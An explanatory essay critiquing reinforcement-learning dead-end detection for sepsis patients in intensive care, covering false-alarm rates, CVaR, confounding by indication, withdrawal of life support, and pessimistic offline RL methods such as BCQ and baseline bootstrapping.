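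Longer-lasting flags were more strongly associated with death. About 0.5 percent of survivors stayed red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6 percent of patients who died. Most fatal stays did not look hopeless at first, since 89.3 percent of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours.

In this study, a patient counts as having died if death came within 48 hours of the final observation. The table counts back from that observation, so the death itself could have come hours or even days later. A patient who died a week after the record ended counts as a survivor, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings.

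Fatemi and colleagues also compared the flags with the clinical notes of three patients who died. In one case, the estimated values dropped sharply soon after doctors had intubated the patient and blood pressure had fallen, and a nurse recorded that the family might choose comfort care. The notes show that low values coincided with grave illness. Fatemi and colleagues also read them as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but in two of the three cases the family or the staff decided to end life support, and in the third the family was still considering it at the last published note. A state is a dead-end only if further treatment would have failed, and a death that follows a decision to end life support can't show that.

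### How many flagged patients survived?

The false-positive rate was only 0.2 percent, but survivors outnumbered deaths in the test group by more than nine to one. Applying the 48-hour rates to the whole group gives about 7.6 flagged patients who died (0.027 × 282) and about 5.3 who survived (0.002 × 2,660). By this estimate, roughly four in ten of the patients judged to be beyond rescue survived.

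The actual counts are smaller, because the percentages include only patients whose records go back that far. The 48-hour percentages for patients who died all correspond to whole numbers out of 185, so 2.7 percent is exactly five people, and the claim that the method can spot dead-ends two days ahead is based on those five deaths. The survivors' percentages are too small for their total to be worked out this way. If the same proportion of survivors had records that long, there were about 1,745 of them, and 0.2 percent is three or four people. The share of flagged patients who survived is still about four in ten, but with only eight or nine flagged patients, one more in either group would change it noticeably.

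At 24 hours the evidence is better. The percentages fit a total of 246 patients who died, of whom 30 were receiving a flagged treatment and 26 were in a flagged state. Under the same assumption about survivors, about 14 survivors were receiving a flagged treatment and about two were in a flagged state. So about a third of the patients receiving a flagged treatment survived, compared with fewer than one in ten of those in a flagged state.

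The D-network alone would have flagged the states of 32 patients who died and about nine who survived. Requiring the second network, the R-network, to flag the same states removed about seven of the nine false alarms but also missed six of the 32 patients who died.

These figures overstate how well the method would work as a bedside alarm, because they are timed backwards from the end of the record, which clinicians can't foresee. A survivor 24 hours before the end of the record is, by the study's definition, 24 hours from recovery. A working system would also score that patient at every earlier step, including the worst hours of the illness, and each step could produce a false alarm. When Fatemi and colleagues selected test patients whose first red or yellow flag had at least 24 hours of record before it and 16 hours after it, 77 of the 151 had survived.

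### Averaging the worst outcomes

Killian and Ghassemi, who cowrote the 2021 paper, worked with Parbhoo on *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that warnings based on a treatment's average return are too optimistic, because a treatment with an acceptable average may still carry a serious chance of disaster. Their method, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of possible returns for each treatment and bases its warnings only on the worst part.

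DistDeD assesses each treatment by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of possible returns. Suppose a network estimates ten equally likely returns for one treatment: −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0. The ordinary average is −0.3. With α at 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two lowest, −0.8. A threshold of −0.5 would flag this treatment on CVaR but not on the average. DistDeD draws 1,000 values per treatment, so with α at 0.1 it averages the lowest 100. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

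The rest of the method follows the original. It uses separate networks for death and recovery and bases its flag on the median treatment. Killian and colleagues also added the penalty from Conservative Q-learning (CQL) during training.

They tested DistDeD on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, of whom 836 died. This time the steps were one hour long. They reported flags 10 hours earlier on average than the original method gave, and a 20 percent improvement in detection. The second figure refers to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By removing one component at a time, Killian and colleagues obtained four scores:

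| | No CQL penalty | With CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average return only | 0.663 (DeD) | 0.769 |
| Distribution of returns | 0.774 | 0.791 (DistDeD) |

The 20 percent is the relative rise from 0.663 to 0.791. It does not mean the method finds 20 percent more of the patients who will die.

### Why exact CVaR cannot rank patients better

The argument for CVaR makes sense in finance, where a loss can take any size. In dead-end detection, a stay has only two possible returns, −1 for death and 0 for recovery. Let p be the probability of death after a treatment, so that the average return is −p. Now line up the possible outcomes from worst to best and keep the worst fraction α. If p is at least α, everything in that fraction is a death and its average is −1. If p is smaller than α, deaths make up p/α of the fraction and recoveries fill the rest, so the average is −p/α. In one formula:

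CVaR = −min(1, p/α)

| Risk of death p | Average return | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 60% | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

Exact CVaR is therefore the ordinary risk on a stretched scale, cut off at −1. A higher-risk patient never gets a better score than a lower-risk one, and all patients with a risk above α get the same score. Taking the median over 25 treatments doesn't change this, because stretching the scale keeps the treatments in the same order. If the networks had learned the true distributions, CVaR could make the alarm more sensitive, as could a less strict threshold on the average, but it could not sort patients any better.

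Using CVaR also weakens the link between low values and dead-ends. With α at 0.1, a patient with a 10 percent risk of death gets a value of −1, the same as a patient certain to die. As Killian and colleagues point out, treatment security still holds because CVaR is never higher than the average. But the rule would then forbid every treatment with a risk of death of 10 percent or more.

### What explains the higher scores?

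DistDeD did rank patients better than DeD, so something other than exact CVaR must explain the improvement. Perhaps the networks learned inexact distributions, with many values between −1 and 0. The spread of those values could provide extra information, for instance if it tends to be wider where records are scarce. CVaR would then penalize uncertainty, a form of pessimism, rather than measure how bad the medical outcome could be.

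Another possibility is that training on distributions simply gives better estimates of the average. The scores are compatible with this, because either addition alone brought most of the improvement. The CQL penalty raised the AUC by 0.106 and the distributions raised it by 0.111, while both together raised it by only 0.128. We would expect this overlap if both changes mainly repaired the same weakness in the original training. Adding distributions to a system that already had the penalty raised the AUC by only 0.022. With 167 deaths in the test group, the sampling error of a single AUC is about 0.02, so this gain could be due to chance.

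The original method, DeD, may also have been at a disadvantage. Killian and colleagues ran 100 rounds of automatic search to find good settings for DistDeD, but for DeD they list the same network size and learning rate as in 2021, when the records came from a different group of patients and had longer time steps. They also tried 50 values of α. In their appendix they describe the reported AUC as the best across these values, but in the caption of their results table they call it an average. If they picked the best of the 50 using the test patients, this would favour DistDeD slightly.

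The experiment with less training data raises a similar doubt. DistDeD's AUC was 0.706 with a quarter of the data, 0.702 with three quarters, and 0.791 with all of it. All of the gain came with the last quarter, which suggests that settings tuned to the full data, or a lucky training run, account for part of the top score. DistDeD still beat DeD at every data size, by 0.054 to 0.150.

DistDeD's performance also depended on how much pessimism the CQL penalty added. A small penalty helped, and the search chose a weight of 0.035. Weights of 0.1 or more lowered the scores considerably, and above 0.2 DistDeD did worse than DeD whatever the value of α. Distinguishing helpful weights from harmful ones required outcome data.

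### Earlier flags and more false alarms

The 10-hour lead is harder to interpret than the AUC. Killian and colleagues kept DeD's published yellow thresholds, −0.15 and 0.85, but chose DistDeD's thresholds, −0.5 and 0.5, from their own data. By the formula for exact CVaR, a threshold of −0.5 with α at 0.1 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of death, while DeD's threshold corresponds to 15 percent. An alarm with a lower risk threshold will go off earlier even if its risk estimates are no better. The lead was also about the same for survivors as for patients who died, so many of the earlier flags were earlier false alarms. A fairer test would adjust both methods to flag the same share of survivors and then compare how early they raise flags.

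Killian and colleagues published the share of patients each method missed, so readers can count the false alarms among the 167 test patients who died and the 1,070 who survived. Here a patient counts as flagged after a single flagged hour.

| Method | Patients who died, flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeD | 68 | 118 | 63% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 64% |
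| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 129 | 364 | 74% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 152 | 744 | 83% |

DeD missed 59 percent of the patients who died, which Killian and colleagues say surprised them. DistDeD with α at 0.1 missed only 9 percent, but it flagged 70 percent of the survivors. About 86 percent of all the test patients survived, as did five in six of those flagged, so a flag at that setting is almost no help in predicting whether a patient will survive. Killian and colleagues present α as something clinicians can adjust to their own tolerance for false alarms. That is reasonable for an early-warning system, where an alarm leads to an extra look at the patient. It is much less reasonable to call the flagged state a dead-end when most of the patients in it survive.

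The row for α = 1 shows how far the learned values are from real probabilities. At that setting CVaR is the average, so DistDeD's threshold of −0.5 should mean a 50 percent risk of death. DeD's threshold should mean a 15 percent risk, so DeD should flag more patients than DistDeD, but it flagged fewer in both groups. DistDeD's values must therefore be lower throughout. The CQL penalty is a likely cause, because the flag depends on the median value of 25 treatments and the penalty lowers the values of treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

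### Would an ordinary mortality predictor do as well?

Neither of the two dead-end studies reports comparing its method with a mortality predictor on the same patients. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a model trained directly on outcomes should not be expected to match theirs, because it lacks the formal connection to the lowest achievable risk. This is true of exact values, but researchers have so far checked the flags only by seeing which patients died, and a mortality predictor is trained to forecast the same thing.

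The closest available comparison is the model in *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Frost, Li and Harris, 2024). It also learns each patient's risk from the estimated risk of later states, but it predicts risk under the care patients actually received, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of treatments that nobody gave.

On MIMIC-IV, Frost and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.87 for death within a day and 0.84 for death within 28 days, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for the SOFA score. *PatientWM* (2026), which tests models that simulate a patient's course, reports an AUC of 0.855 for death in intensive care on the same database. DistDeD's AUC of 0.791 is lower than either model's. The comparison is loose, since Frost and colleagues included many patients without sepsis, some of them recovering from planned operations, and deaths are probably easier to predict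 in such a mixed group. They also calculated AUC from predictions at single moments, while DistDeD's AUC counts any flag during the stay. Still, nothing published suggests that dead-end detection identifies dying patients better than a model that ignores the choice of treatment.

Frost and colleagues also varied the time between successive states during training, from 4 to 120 hours, and got the best overall results with 24 hours. The dead-end studies used steps of four hours and one hour. Short steps put many intermediate estimates between a state and the patient's actual outcome, and each can add error. Longer steps would be awkward for judging treatments that doctors adjust every few hours, but it would be worth measuring how much accuracy is lost with short ones.

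When deaths are rare, even a model with a good AUC, which ranks patients well, will mostly raise alarms about patients who survive. For death in intensive care, *PatientWM* also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.23. This means that about 23% of alarms were followed by a death, averaged over alarm settings from strict to lenient.

### Other hospitals and other diseases

Frost and colleagues tested their predictor on 21,000 patients in Salzburg, where its AUC was still 0.87 for death within a day but fell to 0.79 for death within 28 days. Models trained in the ordinary way on 28-day outcomes fell further, from 0.80 to 0.69. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test dead-end detection (DeD) on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice, and no one appears to have done either by October 2026. The DistDeD study was not a test at another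 hospital, because MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III and partly covers the same years. A separate group applied DeD to patients with septic shock in 2022, but also used records from that hospital.

Published results also appear to be limited to sepsis. On a research page, Killian lists diabetes as a possible application of the framework, and the 2023 paper mentions work in progress with clinicians, but neither seems to have led to a published clinical evaluation.

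Researchers could ask experienced doctors which treatments they would have avoided, which would test the treatment flags without relying on who died. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark for language models that read intensive-care records, includes a similar task. The models must list high-risk actions that could harm the patient in their current condition, and five senior intensive-care physicians provided the annotations. Doctors can be wrong too, especially about sepsis, but their judgement doesn't depend on whether the patient survived. Nobody appears to have compared the flags from DeD or DistDeD with such judgements.

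## Do the flags detect harmful treatments or only dying patients?

Researchers have checked the flags only by seeing which patients died, so a flag can pass the test even if no treatment did any harm. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. That conclusion requires evidence from the records that those patients would have done better on something else.

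### How a helpful drug comes to look deadly

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician had learned to associate treatment with death because the sickest patients receive the most of it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome. It can make a vasopressor look deadly even if the drug helps every patient who receives it.

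Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, in which severity is the only relevant difference between those who got the drug and those who didn't:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 500 | 164 (32.8%) | 500 | 74 (14.8%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups. If all 1,000 patients received it, 220 would die, compared with 280 if nobody did. But in the bottom row, patients on the drug die more than twice as often as patients not on it, because 80 percent of the treated patients were severely ill.

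Suppose a system cannot tell the two groups apart and treats all 1,000 patients as being in one state. If this is the last decision of the stay, it learns a Q_D of −0.328 for the drug and −0.148 for withholding it. Under the 2021 thresholds, the drug gets a red flag and withholding it gets none. The second network gives the same result because it learns from the same patients. Collecting more records wouldn't help, since a million patients in the same proportions would give the same values. Pessimism about rare treatments wouldn't help either, because each option was chosen for 500 patients.

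The remedy is to include severity in the state. Fatemi and colleagues' 44 measurements capture much of it through vital signs, laboratory results and the SOFA score. They don't include chronic illnesses, which the researchers suggest adding, or most of what a doctor learns from scans and examinations. Of the three patients whose notes the researchers published, one had dying tissue in the abdominal wall and another had liver failure. Neither diagnosis is among the 44 measurements, although blood tests would reflect some of the damage.

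### A grave state or a worse treatment

Even a system with exact information about how sick each patient is can flag the wrong treatment. For the severely ill patients in the table, Q_D is −0.40 with the drug and −0.50 without it, so both options get a red flag. For the moderately ill, it is −0.04 with the drug and −0.06 without it, so neither gets one. The drug is the better choice for both groups, but the system flags giving it to the severely ill and doesn't flag withholding it from the moderately ill.

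A low Q_D can mean either that the patient is in grave danger or that the treatment is worse than the alternatives. The two parts can be written separately:

Q_D(s, a) = V_D(s) − H(s, a)

V_D(s) is the value of the safest treatment in the state, and H(s, a) is the extra risk of death from choosing treatment a instead. For the severely ill patients, V_D is −0.40, while H is 0 for the drug and 0.10 for withholding it. A threshold on Q_D mixes the two, but only H measures harm. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a Q_D of −1 and an H of zero. All 25 treatments would be flagged, although none of them could change whether the patient survives, and any treatment that caused the harm was given earlier.

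In the 2021 results, flags on treatments and flags on states both rose as death approached. Four hours before the end of the record, using the D-network alone red-flagged the treatments of 29.7 percent of the patients who died and the states of 26.4 percent. When both networks had to agree, flagged states were more common than flagged treatments from 12 hours before the end onwards. We would expect this if most treatment flags reflected the patient's condition, but the evidence is only indirect because Fatemi and colleagues don't report how much the two kinds of flag overlapped or how large H was for each flagged treatment.

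### Deaths that follow a decision to stop

The records also leave it unclear what counts as a death. Fatemi and colleagues mark a death at the last recorded point at which it is imminent, which they say includes cases where staff disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to stop. These cases receive the same reward of −1 as those where a patient dies despite every effort.

Such decisions are common in intensive care. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which 52 percent of patients who died in intensive care had treatment withheld or withdrawn. Fatemi and colleagues give no such figure for their patients, but all three patients they describe had a do-not-resuscitate order in their notes. In one case, the family agreed to the order about two days before a nurse wrote that the patient would come off the ventilator and receive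 only comfort care. The system's 44 measurements do not include whether a patient has such an order.

Suppose 100 patients look the same in the records. Clinicians continue full treatment for 40, of whom 30 die, and withdraw life support from the other 60, who all die. Recorded mortality is 90 percent. The records can't show what mortality would have been if all 100 had continued full treatment. It would have been 75 percent if the 60 were just like the 40, 90 percent if clinicians had correctly judged that all 60 would die anyway, and 30 percent if all 60 would have survived.

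In principle Q_D should avoid this problem, because it assumes the best treatment at every later step. But the 25 treatments it covers are only combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Taking a patient off a ventilator is not one of them, so the model treats it as something that happens to the patient, like a second infection. For every decision outside those 25 treatments, Q_D is a forecast based on past practice. *From algorithms to action* makes this criticism of ordinary outcome models, which predict what will happen if clinicians keep making the same decisions. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same problem with a widely used Covid-19 mortality score. Its developers recommended it for supporting medical decisions, although it could show only the risk under the treatments in use when they built it.

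Studies cited in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* also found large differences between countries in how clinicians make end-of-life decisions. A system trained at one Boston hospital may therefore learn when doctors there tend to stop treatment, and its warnings could mislead doctors at a hospital with different practices.

One partial check is to repeat the analysis without the patients whose treatment clinicians withdrew. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients* did this for a stroke model and got similar estimates, though it had to identify those patients by a published definition because its researchers could not review individual files. Fatemi and colleagues report no such check. Such omissions are common even in clinical trials. *Methodological management of end-of-life decision data in intensive care studies* reviewed 178 intensive-care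 trials and found that only 35 percent explained how they had handled end-of-life decisions.

Even a careful check would leave some doubt about cause and effect. In Singapore, *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* found that both decisions predicted death in hospital after adjusting for patients' baseline characteristics. Some of those patients might have lived with more treatment. But doctors may have limited treatment because the patients had deteriorated since admission, which would again be confounding by indication.

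### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that has learned from decisions to withdraw life support can also encourage more of them. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would die under full treatment. Clinicians take the flag as a sign that treatment is futile and withdraw life support from half of the flagged patients. Those 50 die, along with 30 of the other 50, for a total of 80 deaths instead of 60.

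The flag has improved by the usual measures. The share of flagged patients who die has risen from 60 to 80 percent, and the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83. Retraining the system on the new records would give it even stronger evidence that such patients cannot be saved.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this pattern a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model's predictions look at least as good as before. The paper proves that this can happen without unusual assumptions about the treatment. If the treatment helps everyone,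 and a hospital switches from treating everyone to treating only the one of two groups with the better predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall.

An early warning that works could make its own measured accuracy worse, because a flag counts as a false alarm if doctors respond to it by saving the patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a drop in predictive accuracy after a model comes into use sometimes reflects a benefit to patients. Fatemi and colleagues warn against denying treatment because of a flag, but only a study of doctors' decisions could show how the word "dead-end" would affect them.

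### Alike until the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues anticipated the objection that the patients who died were different from the start. They took the 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag, and compared the average course of the 77 survivors with that of the 74 who died over both periods.

Before the flag, patients who survived and patients who died had similar average SOFA scores and similar estimated values. Both groups began to deteriorate 4 to 8 hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. After the flag, both groups improved slightly. The survivors kept improving, but estimated values soon fell sharply for those who died. The pattern was similar with looser thresholds. The treatments patients received also had clearly worse estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 options, even among patients who recovered.

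They conclude from this that patients could still have been saved around the time of the flag, that safer treatments were available, and that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into a dead-end. They say the similarity before the flag "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different".

The similarity is weaker evidence than that. Suppose half of the patients had an infection that resisted their antibiotics, and none of the 44 measurements revealed it. Both groups could look the same until the flag and then separate as the antibiotics worked or failed, even if the doses of fluids and vasopressors made no difference. The averages would look much like those in the study.

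The way the researchers selected patients also makes the groups more alike. Every patient in the comparison was unflagged until the same moment and then crossed a threshold, so their estimated values had to be fairly close. The comparison includes 26 percent of the test patients who died but only 3 percent of those who survived. These survivors are therefore an unusually sick minority, and their resemblance to dying patients is weak evidence about survivors in general. The groups of 77 and 74 are also small enough that the study could miss a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation, even in the variables it measured. That is roughly one point on the SOFA score, if scores vary as much as they do in the whole cohort.

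The timing of the treatment increase is ambiguous too. Heavy doses of fluids and vasopressors could have made patients worse, but doctors also give more of both when they see a patient getting worse. It is hard to tell which came first when the data are in four-hour steps.

The comparison with safer-rated treatments is more relevant because it compares treatments in the same state. But random errors in the estimates also produce a gap. If all 25 treatments were equally good and their estimates differed only through independent, normally distributed errors, the fifth-highest estimate would still be about 0.9 standard deviations above the true value, on average. Some treatments would therefore look safer than the one the patient received. To show that the gap is real, researchers would need to find it again with networks trained on separate groups of patients, and even then the same confounding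 could affect both sets of networks.

### Does the dose change the course of the illness?

If fluids and vasopressors often pushed patients towards death, a model given the doses should predict the next few hours better than one without them. Park and colleagues found almost no such advantage in their forecasts of illness severity. They also tested the trained models by replacing each patient's real doses with zero or with doses taken from other records. The typical forecast errors under the three sets of doses differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity scores and no more than 0.1 for the third, SOFA.

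Park and colleagues suggest that differences in outcome may come mainly from chance or from patient characteristics missing from the records. If so, the flags may not be finding harmful treatments.

However, their result does not show that the doses are harmless, because confounding can hide a real effect. If vasopressors help but doctors give them to patients who are about to get worse, the benefit and the decline can cancel out, and the dose will seem to make no difference. The models also forecast severity over at most 18 hours, so they could have missed later deaths, or serious harm to a small number of patients. Park and colleagues also suggest that doctors may choose only among a few safe doses with similar effects, or that the method of filling in missing measurements may have made patients look more alike than they were.

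### How much hidden bias would it take?

Researchers can't measure confounding by something that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. In the invented table, 160 of the 400 severely ill patients who received the drug died, as did 50 of the 100 who didn't receive it. If the drug had no effect, those 210 patients would have died with or without it. Doctors gave it to 160 of them (76 percent) and to 240 of the 290 survivors (83 percent). That difference of seven percentage points in how often doctors treated the two groups is enough to create the apparent ten-point benefit.

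Sensitivity analysis makes this general by setting a limit, Γ, on how far hidden information could have shifted the odds of receiving a treatment from the average odds in that state. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. Let e be the share of patients in the state who received the treatment and p their death rate. Each treated patient then gets a weight, to allow for the possibility that patients like them are more or less common in the whole state than among the treated. The weights must average 1 and lie between these limits:

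w_low = e + (1 − e)/Γ and w_high = e + (1 − e)Γ

Giving the deaths as much weight as possible produces the highest risk compatible with the data, which is the smaller of p × w_high and 1 − (1 − p) × w_low. Giving them as little weight as possible produces the lowest, which is the larger of p × w_low and 1 − (1 − p) × w_high. For the severely ill patients, the possible risks are:

| Γ | Risk of death with the drug | Risk of death without it |
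|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 38–42% | 42–58% |
| 2 | 36–46% | 30–70% |

The two ranges meet at Γ = 1.25, and above that value the data can't be used to tell which option is safer. The range is wider for withholding the drug because fewer patients went without it. Before calling a treatment harmful, an analyst would want its entire range to lie above the range for some alternative, at a value of Γ that doctors find believable.

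Sequences of decisions make the problem much harder, because the weights multiply from one step to the next. With 18 decisions and Γ at 1.25, a patient's weight could reach about 2.4 if every treatment they received was one that clinicians chose 80 percent of the time, and about 46 if clinicians chose each one only 5 percent of the time. At 46, the range of possible risks would probably be too wide to be useful.

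Researchers can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions. They can assume that hidden information affected only one decision, such as whether to start a vasopressor, so that the weights don't multiply. Or they can assume that the hidden factors change independently at every step, which lets an algorithm use the worst permitted weighting each time it updates a Q-value. The second assumption might suit a doctor's passing impression of a patient, but not frailty or an unrecorded cancer, which would influence every decision of the stay.

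Neither dead-end study reports an analysis of this kind. Fatemi and colleagues leave what they call "the causal entanglement of outcome and sequential treatments" to current and future work. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian and colleagues acknowledge that recorded treatment decisions can depend on confounding information such as a patient's lifestyle or insurance status, and state that they make no causal claims about the effect of any action on outcomes. This position is reasonable for a system that only warns that a patient is in danger, but it is harder to maintain for one that names treatments to avoid, because the patient benefits only if the treatment given instead is safer.

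## How do pessimistic methods avoid treatments the data cannot vouch for?

A system that recommends safer alternatives has to compare treatments that clinicians used often with ones they rarely used. Suppose that, among patients in the same clinical state, 2,000 received treatment A and 80 percent survived, while 200 received treatment B and 82 percent survived. Only four received treatment C, and all four survived. A system that picks the treatment with the highest survival rate would recommend C, although all four could easily have survived by chance.

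A pessimistic system first subtracts a penalty that is larger when there are fewer records. A simple choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment:

| Treatment | Patients | Survival | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.778 |
| B | 200 | 0.82 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The cautious rule picks A. B may be better, but its lead of two percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about three points. The penalty contains a square root because the typical error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients halve the error. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with this penalty, a treatment's true survival rate falls below its score in at most 13.5 percent of datasets.

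The system's designers choose the size of the penalty. If the system subtracts only 0.4/√n, C still scores highest. From about 0.42/√n upwards, A scores highest. B doesn't score highest at any setting.

### Carrying the penalty back through the stay

A hospital stay involves many decisions, so the penalty has to reach the earlier ones too. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision:

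1. Estimate the value of each treatment from the records, using the scores already worked out for the states it leads to.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ that reflects how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Trim any score outside the possible range, for example below zero.
4. Choose the treatment with the highest score and give that score to the state.
5. Move one step earlier and repeat.

Programs that can experiment often add a bonus for unfamiliar actions so that they will try them. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts the bonus instead, as in step 2.

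This corrects the error that spreads when a system takes a maximum over noisy estimates. In the earlier example, all 25 treatments in a late state gave a 60 percent chance of survival, but four lucky patients on a rare treatment raised the state's value to the highest possible value. If 400 patients received each common treatment, those treatments now score about 0.55 and the rare one scores 0.50. The state's value is therefore about 0.55, so earlier decisions are based on a slight underestimate instead of a large overestimate.

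The penalties also add up, so a long stay scores lower than a short one with the same outcome. With 400 records behind each decision, the deductions over 18 four-hour steps total 18 × 0.05, or 0.90, and a course of treatment that every patient survives would score only 0.10.

Penalties large enough for a mathematical guarantee are harsher still. The version in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) is

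Γ = C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n

Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of treatments, δ the accepted chance of failure and C an unspecified constant. The logarithm is needed because the guarantee must hold for every state, treatment and step at once. With 18 steps, 750 states, 25 treatments and δ at 0.05, it comes to about 15.7. If C is 1 and the values are rescaled so that certain survival counts as 1, a treatment needs about 247 records in a state before its penalty drops below the full range of possible values. The AI Clinician had only slightly more records than that per state for all 25 treatments combined. Anyone applying the method to hospital data would have to use a much smaller penalty and give up the formal guarantee.

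### What the theory promises

Jin and colleagues require Γ to be at least as large as the true estimation error for every state and treatment, with high probability. If it is, the policy's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2 × (the sum of Γ over the steps, averaged over the path the best policy would take)

In the example of the three treatments, suppose that B is really the best and that each estimate is off by at most 1/√n. A's true survival rate is at least its score, which is at least B's score. B's score is at most two penalties below B's true rate, because the estimate may be one penalty too low and the method then subtracts another. A's true survival rate is therefore at most 2 × 0.071, or about 14 percentage points, below B's. The penalty on C does not affect this bound.

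This result is useful mainly because the records need good evidence only about the good treatments. A policy can even outperform the clinicians who produced the data, provided they gave the better treatments often enough for the benefit to show in the records. But a pessimistic method cannot discover a cure that clinicians hardly ever tried. If C is the best treatment, the same bound allows a loss of 100 percentage points, so it gives no guarantee.

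Guaranteeing a loss of at most five percentage points over an 18-step stay would require about 518,000 records for each decision on the best path, even with the small penalty of 1/√n. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely. For tasks with a certain linear structure, every algorithm has some case in which its loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the best path. This is a worst-case result, so a less cautious method could still do better at a particular hospital.

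Their only assumption about the data is that the outcome and the next state depend only on the recorded state and treatment, apart from chance. Clinicians may choose treatments for any reason except a factor that affects survival and is missing from the recorded state. This assumption matters a great deal in medicine because confounding by indication breaks it. Collecting more records then makes Γ smaller but doesn't remove the error.

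### Allowing only what clinicians usually do

A support constraint excludes unfamiliar treatments before the system chooses the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 along with their analysis of extrapolation error. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to the combinations of state and action in the data. They designed it for robots, whose movements vary continuously, so it generates likely actions with a neural network and picks the best of them.

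A grid of 25 treatments allows a simpler version, which Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) set out in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. One network learns to predict the probability G(a|s) that the people or programs behind the data would choose each action. A second learns Q-values. The system may choose a treatment only if

G(a|s) / max G(a′|s) > τ

so its probability must exceed a fraction τ of the most common treatment's probability. The same restriction applies during training, when the system takes the maximum over later treatments. This is essential, because an inflated estimate for an excluded treatment could otherwise still raise the values of earlier decisions.

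In the example, clinicians gave B 10 percent as often as A, and C 0.2 percent as often as A. With τ at 0.3, the setting in the 2019 paper, the method allows only A. At 0.05 it also allows B and chooses it, since B has the higher survival of the two at 82 percent. At zero it excludes nothing and becomes ordinary Q-learning, while a τ close to 1 leaves only the treatment clinicians gave most often.

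The cut-off depends on how common a treatment is relative to the others, not on how many patients received it. In a database a thousand times larger, 4,000 patients would have received C, enough to judge it by, but BCQ would still exclude it. A penalty of 1/√n would fall to 0.016, allowing C to be chosen if its patients kept surviving. BCQ can also allow treatments with almost no evidence behind them. If a state has only six records, with A given three times, B twice and C once, all three treatments pass the 0.3 cut-off.

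Fujimoto and colleagues tested the simpler version on nine Atari video games, using ten million recorded moves from a single partly trained program. The simpler version beat every other method they tried in every game. In most games, however, it played only as well as the program that produced the data did without its deliberate random moves. They described this as closer to robust imitation than to real learning from the records.

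### Leaving rare treatments at the clinicians' rate

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) directly uses the number of records of each treatment in each state. The analyst sets a minimum number. If a treatment has fewer records than that in a given state, the new policy gives it as often as clinicians did in that state. The policy assigns the remaining probability to the highest-valued treatment among those with enough records.

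With a minimum of 100 patients, only C is too rare. The policy gives C to 0.2 percent of patients, as clinicians did, and B to everyone else. With a minimum of 500, B is too rare as well. The policy then does what clinicians did, giving A to 90.7 percent of patients, B to 9.1 percent and C to 0.2 percent.

This method treats a lack of evidence differently from BCQ. It neither bans C nor expands its use, because clinicians may have had a good reason to give it to a few patients. But the method works well only if the minimum is well chosen. With a minimum of 100 patients, it moves nearly everyone from A to B because of a difference that could easily be chance.

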